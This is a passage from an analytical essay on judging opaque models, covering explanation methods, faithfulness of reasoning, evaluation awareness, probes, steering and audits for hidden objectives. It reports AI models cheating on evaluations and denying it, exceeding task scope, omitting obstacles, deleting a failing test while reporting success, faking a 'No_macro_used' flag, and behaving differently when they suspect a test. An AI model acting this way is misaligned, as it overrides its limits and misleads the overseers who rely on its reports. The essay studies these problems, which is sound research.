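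The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned only one of two groups about possible misleading cues. People who saw only the predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. Those who saw explanations but had no warning gave it 3, whichever of three explanation methods they saw. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. With one method, which lists the training pictures that most influenced a decision, people also gave the normal model a 3, so it may just have made them doubtful in general.

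With a warning, only TCAV brought the median for the faulty model down to 2. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output. It works well for a tag if the user thinks to ask about tags.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting cues unknown to the user. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. The two conclusions are partly compatible, because the explanations of a faulty and a normal model can differ statistically without a person noticing. Someone who has only one model also has no normal version to compare it with.

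All these results come from images. Adebayo and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Bastings and colleagues on text classifiers, in which an attribution method's success depended on the task and the planted cue. Unlike the pixels in an X-ray, each input in the lender's data has a name, so the hour of submission would appear as "hour of submission". But a loan officer would still have to notice it among 2,400 inputs and find it strange.

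### Hints in multiple-choice questions

A language model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer, even though it looks like a more direct explanation than a heat map. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail did not show that the reasoning was complete.

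Further training that rewarded models for correct final answers made them mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off without solving the problem. In another experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. A reward that depends only on the final answer gives a model no incentive to write down how it reached that answer.

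Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, with 498 questions on academic subjects. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Text hints changed a model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

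The kind of hint mattered a great deal, and so did the method of deciding whether the reasoning had acknowledged it:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
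| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The figures for the professor differ so widely because the two methods measure different things. The keyword search counted any reference to what the professor believes, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentions that a professor favours C but then presents a physics argument as its reason for choosing C, the keyword search would count the response and Claude Sonnet 4 might not. Young did not have people label any cases, so it is hard to say which method is more accurate.

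The same uncertainty affects comparisons between studies. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the model itself may have changed. A single percentage for the faithfulness of a model's reasoning therefore means little unless readers know which hints and judge were used.

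Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked for exactly one option, and a short answer naturally leaves out its reasons. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the answers would miss most references to the hint.

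The problem also occurs with ordinary questions, not only in artificial tests with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases in which a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, if a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter, at least one of its arguments must be wrong. Models trained to reason at length did better, but were still not entirely faithful.

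### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these studies mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A network's calculation involves many influences at once, so any short description must omit some. Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then applied other tests to the same reasoning.

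One test replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using what it had written. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful texts, and in one setting it changed for 60%. Another test changes the model's weights so that it unlearns one step of the reasoning. For one of the three models, at least half of the texts the researchers could test this way contained a step that mattered to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also found that some of a hint's influence can pass through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, for example if the hint leads a model to write arguments for the suggested option.

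They also generated 128 answers to each question to see whether a model that omitted the hint once would mention it on another try. If $n$ of these answers follow the hint and $c$ of those mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over the questions. With 16 tries, Google's gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the professor at least once about 90% of the time. The other two models stayed below 50%, and more tries made little difference for hints hidden in tags or in the formatting of the examples.

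The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentions the professor on only 13% of tries has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 tries, and most users read only one answer. The figure does suggest that it is useful to ask an important question several times and compare the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint does not prove that the rest of an explanation is false. But an incomplete explanation can be as misleading as a false one when a reader uses it to predict unseen cases. Suppose a model gives reasons for choosing C and never mentions the professor's hint. A reader would expect the model to choose C without the hint too. In these experiments that prediction is always wrong, because the researchers include only cases in which the model gave another answer without the hint.

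### Asking models about their own rule-breaking

A user could also ask a model, after it finishes a task, whether it broke any rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. In the tests it covers, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The model may hack the system, but only within set limits. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task or breaks a stated rule, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

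Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* describes a test in which researchers could compare a record of what each model did with the model's own account, without having planted a cause. AISI ran five models 475 times each, and all five attempted to cheat in some runs, for instance by looking for solutions on the internet or attacking systems that were not part of the task. One task was impossible because of a mistake in its setup, and the model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

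When the researchers asked about these attempts, the models did not consistently acknowledge them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often a model admitted the action but called it allowed. AISI thinks some of these replies may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. Calling the action allowed is a less serious failure than denying it, because a user who learns what the model did can decide whether it was acceptable. Asking a model to list what it did is therefore better than asking whether it cheated, and checking the log is better still.

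Reading the reasoning was not enough either, because the models often wrote nothing about cheating before they did it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it cheated. Other models considered whether a step would count as cheating and then took it. AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor that reads both reasoning and actions. The monitor may have missed some, probably those that left the fewest traces in the reasoning.

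Models can also leave out more routine problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card as saying that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. If an agent reports that it has finished and doesn't mention a missing file, its user may assume the file was there.

### When a model has to write things down

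Defenders of written reasoning can reply that a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them again, as a person does with long division on paper, so the text must contain something the model needs. Someone monitoring an agent might therefore find its plan for a complicated break-in there, even if the same agent never mentions that a professor influenced its answer to a quiz.

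This reply sets a lower standard than faithfulness. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. Reasoning that leaves out many influences can still be good enough for catching such behavior. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning may remain highly informative for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal calculation.

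Some experiments support the reply. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. Researchers can therefore check how much a model depends on its written steps in a particular kind of task, and trust the steps more where it depends on them heavily. Even there, the model needs to write down only its working, such as the steps of a calculation, and can leave out why it chose that goal. Roger and Greenblatt also showed that models can encode reasoning in text in ways that human readers don't recognise.

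The protection may also not last. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes readable reasoning as a valuable but fragile way to see into a model, and suggests that developers might forgo a small gain in capability to keep reasoning readable. Newer models already need written steps less. In AISI tests that the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models.

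### What a mention or a silence is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that some fault, such as reliance on a hint, determined a model's answer. If the fault is at work, the explanation mentions it with probability $m$. If it isn't, the explanation mentions it anyway with probability 5%, a figure assumed here for illustration. After an explanation that doesn't mention the fault, the probability that it was at work is

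$$\frac{0.1\,(1-m)}{0.1\,(1-m) + 0.9 \times 0.95}.$$

With $m = 25\%$, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, silence lowers the 10% probability to about 8%, and a mention raises it to about 36%. With $m = 89.9\%$, the highest rate in Young's study, silence lowers it to about 1%, and a mention raises it to about 67%.

Silence from the second model is fairly strong evidence if its average rate applies to the fault in question. But that average covers five kinds of planted hint, and the rate can vary enormously within one model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint about the grader 96.4% of the time and the hint about the professor's opinion 24.2% of the time. The rate for a fault that nobody has thought of is unknown and could be close to zero. The lender could measure $m$ for faults like the midnight rule by planting several of them in copies of its model, but this wouldn't give it the rate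 for a different kind of fault.

An explanation can also include an input the model didn't use, as the maps that highlighted the hospital tag did. But the tester can check this by changing that input and running the model again. If the explanation gives only sensible reasons, such as income and missed payments, the lender still doesn't know which other inputs to change.

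## What looking inside the model adds to a test

The lender has no more inputs to suspect, but it owns its model, so it can also study the values the network computes before it produces a score. Suppose the lender wants to know whether the network treats newcomers (recent arrivals who already have a mortgage) as a separate group. The lender can look for signs of this among the 1,000 units in the first layer.

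### Probes, features and steering

The simplest probe compares averages. The lender makes up some applications from newcomers and some from other people, runs the model on both, and records the activations $a$, one number per unit. It subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, $v = \bar a_{\text{new}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}$. For any further application, it calculates how far the activations lie along that direction:

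$$s = \frac{a\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If there were only two units, their activations might average (2, 5) for newcomers and (2, 1) for other people. These averages differ only in the second unit, so the direction runs along that unit. An application with activations (7, 4) therefore scores 4, which is closer to the newcomers' 5 than to the others' 1, and the probe classifies it as a newcomer's.

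A successful probe shows a correlation. It establishes that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The lender's inputs include the date of the move and the mortgage, so some units will almost certainly vary with them, even if no later layer uses that variation. The probe could work equally well on model A, which scores newcomers like anyone else, and on model B, which rejects them.

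The lender also had to think of newcomers before it could build the probe. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require a list of suspects. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first one's activations from a large stock of directions $d_i$ while using only a few at a time:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \quad\text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

Here $b$ is a constant. Researchers call each direction a feature, and $f_i$ is its strength on a given input. They name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest, so the name is a hypothesis. A feature labelled "new arrivals" might respond to any short address history, and so also be strong for a lifelong resident who has just moved house.

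To find out whether a direction affects the output, researchers steer:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{old}} + \lambda v.$$

A positive $\lambda$ strengthens the direction and a negative one suppresses it. If adding the newcomer direction raises an ordinary applicant's estimated risk from 10% to 40%, the direction has a causal effect on the score. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but the change is artificial and may push the activations to values that no real application produces.

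When researchers alter a feature inside a model, the direction of the effect can also mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. A feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. The model searched less when researchers suppressed the feature, and did the task by ordinary means. It also searched less when they strengthened the feature, because it then refused the task as unsafe. Someone who had only strengthened the feature might have concluded that it prevents dangerous behaviour.

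### Measuring awareness that a model does not state

Testers of language models have mainly used these methods to find out whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Counting how often models mention being tested can give the wrong trend. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the Institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason to look at activations. Asking a model afterwards changes its input, so its answer doesn't establish what it had recognised during the test.

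Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 when testing it in 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers the effects of suppression in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer simulated conversations.

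For Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic used a newer tool called an activation verbalizer. Researchers trained an earlier version of the same model to describe in words the content of the activations at one point in a text. They applied the tool just before each of the model's replies in automated audits, in which another model invents a scenario and plays the user. They first removed the audits that told the model it was being tested or otherwise mentioned evaluation.

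In the remaining audits, 83.0% of replies showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and 9.4% were unclear. The other 7.6% showed awareness, but in most of those cases the model didn't mention it. In one scenario, a customer of a fictional credit union asked to add a beneficiary and hinted at suicide. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as someone who might be in distress, while the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety test.

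To check for false alarms, the researchers also ran the verbalizer on about 2,700 replies from real use of Claude Code inside the company. It detected awareness in seven, or about 0.3%. Anthropic warns that the rate might be higher in real situations with more at stake, which look more like the audits.

The share of conversations with unstated awareness matters more than the share of replies, since a model that recognises a test once may act on it from then on. Unstated awareness appeared in 28.7% of the audit conversations. If the model always behaved well in those, and the other conversations resembled real use, 3,000 conversations without a failure would bound the real failure rate at $3/(3{,}000\times 0.713)$, or about 0.14%, instead of 0.1%. The correction is small, but it assumes the verbalizer detects every case of unstated awareness.

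The researchers then suppressed awareness in an early version of the model and repeated the audits. They built three directions from pairs of prompts, one for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. For comparison, they also suppressed directions built from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. Suppressing the three awareness directions made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more.

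Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Cooperation with harmful instructions from the system's operator rose less, as did deception, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally did. So the ordinary audits probably made this version look somewhat safer than it was, mostly on misuse.

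Later models seem to recognise tests more often. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had shown only modest effects on behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the Mythos 5.2 card that 43% of the model's audits scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

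This figure can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single replies whether or not awareness affected a choice. cheema also objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. This matters because awareness biases a test only if it changes the failure rate. A suppression experiment can estimate that change. Without one, a reader who knows that awareness influenced 43% of audits still doesn't know whether to adjust the failure rate up or down.

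Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also stated their suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and that the company also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and outside testing.

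### Checking the readings against a known answer

All these measurements share a weakness because nobody knows which prompts the model really recognised as tests. To build a model for which they would know this, Donnelly and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models add the sign § to their replies whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep adding the sign but stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning.

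The sign mostly worked as intended. When the system prompt identified the model as one of the company's, the model added § to 99.7% of its answers on a standard multiple-choice exam and to 14.8% of its replies to ordinary chat messages. It added § to only 5.0% of its replies to a set of harmful requests, but to 94.3% when the prompt also said that it was being evaluated. When the prompt said that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every set of questions where the researchers tried this.

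They then tested whether interpretability methods could predict from the activations which replies would contain the sign. They built every method on the original model, so that none could learn what § meant. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, where guessing gives 0.5. The best of 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce, reached 0.72. Activation Oracles, which answer questions about activations and are related to Anthropic's verbalizer, reached 0.63. On one of the four sets, none of these clearly beat guessing.

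A probe can score well by picking up the wrong thing. One probe meant to detect awareness scored 0.93 on a set of reasoning puzzles, but at or slightly below chance on the other three sets. Every puzzle prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. A researcher who tested the probe only on the puzzles might have concluded that it detected awareness almost perfectly.

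The result doesn't directly refute Anthropic's measurements. It comes from one model, and the extra training may have changed how that model represents tests, which would put methods built on the original at a disadvantage. The model's signal also tracked the look of exam questions much more than evidence of a tester's intentions, which matters more in a safety audit. But this should have been a fairly easy case, because the cues were conspicuous and the model was trained to signal what it had recognised. Anthropic's own probe for Mythos Preview was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the 7.6% could be much too high or much too low.

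A probe can also separate tests from real use without tracking whether the model would say it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe separated benchmark questions from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probe scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to write that it was being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction predicted this at least as well as the probe.

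Steering along the same directions still made models talk about tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a four-level scale from 0 to 3. Steering along a direction can therefore change what a model writes, even if that direction does not explain what the model writes without steering.

In small models, apparent awareness of being tested may be little more than a reaction to formatting. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether prompts came from tests. They tried to reverse the verdict on 200 prompts that the models firmly judged to be tests. Steering alone succeeded for 27% of prompts on average, rewording the prompt for 48%, and both together for about 71%. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons the models gave.

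### What a steering effect has to beat

Steering a model hard enough in almost any direction will change its behaviour, so researchers compare the effect of a chosen direction with that of random ones. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how much this comparison proves. They took a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistaken views, built from the average difference between paired examples, and compared it with 960 others. They adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them disturbed the model's output on neutral text by about the same amount, because directions of equal length can disrupt the model to very different degrees.

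A third of the comparison directions were purely random. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so these were unlikely to resemble the original. None of the 320 had as large an effect. Another third were random mixtures of the eight directions in which the activations vary most, and none of those had as large an effect either.

The last third came from the original pairs, with the sign of each difference reversed at random:

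$$v_{\text{random}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = +1 \text{ or } -1.$$

Four of these 320 had a larger effect than the original. That gives a probability of about 1.6%, too high to meet the 1% standard the researchers had set in advance. The original direction also pushed the model clearly the wrong way on at least seven of the 128 questions.

This looks like a failure, but Luo and colleagues found that some of the random directions in the comparison closely resembled the original. If all the differences $d_i$ were the same, reversing some of them at random and rescaling the result would give either the original direction or its exact opposite. Real differences vary, but a quarter of the sign-reversed directions still pointed largely the same way as the original (a cosine of at least 0.5, where 1 means identical). The four that outperformed the original all had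 cosines above 0.80, so they were nearly copies of it. The researchers kept their negative verdict and recommend that anyone using this comparison also report how closely the random directions resemble the original.

A direction that makes a model continue English text in French did pass their full procedure, beating all three groups in both models they tried. Even this result was sensitive to small departures from the statistical assumptions.

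Anthropic's comparison for Mythos Preview was stricter than one using pure noise, because Anthropic built the irrelevant directions from pairs of sentences, as it did the real ones. But it set their strength by size, not by how much they disturbed the model's output on neutral text. Some of the increase in cooperation with misuse could therefore come from directions that simply disrupt the model more, including its tendency to refuse. Some could also arise because many safety tests consist of harmful requests. A direction for "this is a test" may therefore partly be a direction for "this request is harmful", and suppressing that would make any model more compliant.

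### Finding a fault that nobody has named

Researchers already know to look for evaluation awareness. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors could discover a fault in a model without being told what it was. They first trained a model on documents describing errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to hide that it was doing so. The model did whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

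Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Successful methods included examining sparse autoencoder features, trying to get the model to reveal its objective, and searching the training data.

The experiment can't show whether the teams succeeded because of the weights or the data, since the same teams had both, though the result is often presented as a success for interpretability. Someone who searches the training documents and finds many about errors in reward models has a strong lead without looking at any activations. Black-box methods did better as well in a later study by researchers who knew the answer. The model had learned not to reveal its secret when replying as the assistant, but it could reveal it when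 asked to write the user's side of the conversation.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and do not admit to it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other models to produce varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent, apparently because it failed to make good use of their output.

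Anthropic has used features to search for unknown faults during training. It flagged training episodes of Mythos Preview in which features linked to deception, cheating or unsafe behaviour were unusually strong, and people then read the most worrying ones. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be graded on.

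In another episode, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of small program. It used them anyway and defined a variable called No_macro_used, set to "True", which had no other function. The verbalizer described this as an attempt to mislead a checker, though the model had written nothing about one. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a checker had caused the behaviour. But anyone who reads the script can see the macros and the false label without having to trust the verbalizer.

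### Why a clean reading does not show absence

A probe measures one direction and ignores the rest. If $u$ is any change in the activations perpendicular to $v$, then

$$(a+u)\cdot v = a\cdot v,$$

so the probe gives the same score with and without the change. In a layer of 1,000 units, there are 999 independent directions like this. A probe for newcomers could read zero on an application that the network singles out by some other route. This is the same difficulty that a black-box tester has with a model that registers a distinction the tester cannot see, except that here the blind spot is in the instrument.

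A sparse autoencoder covers many more directions, but it can also miss things. In a third training episode, Mythos Preview had to fix failing tests without modifying any test files. It deleted one that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10% of the points in the text, but the researchers found no autoencoder feature for a grader. They trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

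That judgement is reasonable, but it makes another of Anthropic's inferences look less secure. An early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, then wrote a search so broad that it returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the search was an honest mistake. It probably was, but an autoencoder that lacks a feature for graders may also lack one for some kinds of planning.

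Even a complete record of a network's activations may not show which explanation of its behaviour is correct. Suppose a network takes two yes-or-no inputs and returns "yes" if exactly one of them is true. It might check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it might check whether only the first is true or only the second is. Both procedures give the right output for all four possible combinations of inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined very small networks trained on such logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several procedures could match the same activations.

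This makes no practical difference for the four inputs, because there are no other cases. In a large network, researchers can check a proposed mechanism on only some inputs, and two mechanisms that agree on all of those may predict different outputs elsewhere. This is the same problem as with A and B, the two credit models with identical test results. But researchers who can look inside the model can change intermediate values as well as inputs, which gives them more experiments that can each rule out some mechanisms.

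### How many cases a probe needs

Srivastava, whose theorems show how badly a black-box tester can misjudge a model with rare triggers, also considers a tester with a probe that detects the trigger state. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of triggers that the probe flags and $\alpha_0$ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. The probe's quality is

$$\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1,$$

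which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. To estimate the average loss in deployment to within $e$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of a larger error, Srivastava's theorem asks for

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 e^2}\log\frac{12}{\eta}$$

cases from deployment and as many again from the test distribution. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, $\gamma = 0.8$. For an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, $e = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.05$, so

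$$m \ge \frac{18}{0.64\times 0.0025}\times \log 240 \approx 62{,}000.$$

The formula doesn't depend on how rare the triggers are in testing, which is why the black-box tester failed. But it requires cases from deployment, which the black-box tester didn't have. If the lender had 62,000 of next year's applications, it could see without a probe that half of them came from newcomers. If someone could check the outcomes of deployment cases directly, about 740 cases would give the same accuracy, by Hoeffding's inequality. A probe is therefore worth using only when people can collect deployment cases but can't tell which ones went wrong, as with wrongful rejections.

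The proof also contains an error. Its correction of the average losses on flagged and unflagged cases for the probe's mistakes doesn't properly account for how common triggers are. Suppose one deployment case in ten is a trigger, and each trigger causes a loss of 1 while other cases cause none. The true average loss is then 10%. With the same 90% probe, Srivastava's estimate would settle at about 1.2% however many cases the tester collected, so 62,000 cases do not guarantee the stated accuracy.

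The first part of the method, which estimates how common the trigger state is, does work. If the probe flags a share $\hat q$ of deployment cases, the estimated share of triggers is

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - (1-\alpha_0)}{\gamma}.$$

In the example, the probe would flag 18% of cases, and $(0.18-0.10)/0.8$ gives the correct 10%. About 1,150 deployment cases are enough to get within five percentage points with 95% confidence. A developer that knows $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ could use this method to estimate how often a model in real use takes its situation for a test. To measure those two values, the developer needs cases in which it already knows the model's state, and Donnelly and colleagues had to build a special model to get such cases.

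Very rare states are harder to detect reliably. If 100,000 applications include one newcomer, a probe that is right 90% of the time will wrongly flag about 10,000 of the others.

### How much to expect from interpretability

Dario Amodei made a hopeful case for interpretability in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the aim to a brain scan for AI models and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The argument for investing in it is that a model may one day be able to hide its aims in everything it writes and does during a test, but the computation that produces its behaviour must still happen somewhere in the network.

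Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to such hopes about ten days later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda argued that current methods leave part of every network unexplained, so they can't rule out deception in that part. Nanda still thought interpretability worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several, and pointed out that black-box methods also have serious gaps.

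Research from 2026 supports Nanda's doubt that these methods can rule faults out. The best methods could not reliably detect awareness in a model trained to signal it, and Anthropic's autoencoder lacked a feature that the verbalizer's output suggested it should have. Amodei's hope looks better founded for finding faults, since features and verbalizers helped researchers find false labels and deleted tests, which people could then confirm by reading the record. To claim that these methods detect most problems, a developer would need to know how often they miss one. So far, researchers can measure that only for faults they planted themselves.

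How long the readings stay useful may also depend on what developers do with them. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems it had found using features, but it never used the features as a training signal. If it had rewarded Mythos Preview for keeping activation of a "strategic manipulation" feature low, the model could have learned to stop manipulating, or to manipulate in a way the feature no longer detected.

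## Whether a good test record justifies reliance without understanding

If looking inside a network can't rule out a hidden fault, the lender may wonder whether it needs to understand it at all. The lender has always employed loan officers who can't fully explain their judgements, and most people take medicines without knowing how they work. Some philosophers think the right kind of record is enough to justify relying on an AI model too.

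### The argument from reliability

The view comes from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in the 1970s. According to this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. People could tell by looking that there was a tree in front of them long before anyone understood the eye. Applied to AI models, the argument goes as follows:

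1. If a process is reliable, people are justified in believing its outputs.
2. People can show that a process is reliable without knowing how it works.
3. Therefore, a model's opacity does not by itself prevent people from being justified in believing its outputs.

The conclusion is modest. It doesn't imply that any particular model is reliable, or that opacity never makes reliability harder to show.

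In premise 1, "reliable" has to mean more than having a good record. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, adopts William Alston's definition, on which a method is reliable if it would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases if those cases arose. The lender's model made no wrongful rejections in 3,000 cases, but its reliability in this sense also depends on how it would handle applications that nobody has sent yet. Someone also has to choose the range, and Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, report Stefan Buijsman's argument that a process need only be reliable in circumstances similar enough to the actual ones. That helps a lender whose applicants are much alike, but the lender still has to decide which similarities count.

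Premise 1 also covers only the belief that was tested. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted pneumonia patients' risk and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who took the low score to mean that a patient needed less care would have endangered the patient. Similarly, the lender's test supports the belief that a rejected applicant would default on the loan they asked for, but not that they would default on a smaller one.

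### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to defend opaque models in medicine. Ratti and Zuchowski explain in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* that London describes much medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors know that a treatment is associated with improvement but have no theory to explain why. They can still rely on the treatment because of randomised trials, which use chance to decide who receives it and then compare the results.

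Understanding can also mislead when nobody tests it. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory sounded sensible, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false.

These cases are good evidence for premise 2. They don't show that the usual tests of AI models are as informative as a drug trial. Also, a doctor who prescribes aspirin relies on much more than a count of successes.

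### What Durán adds to the bare record

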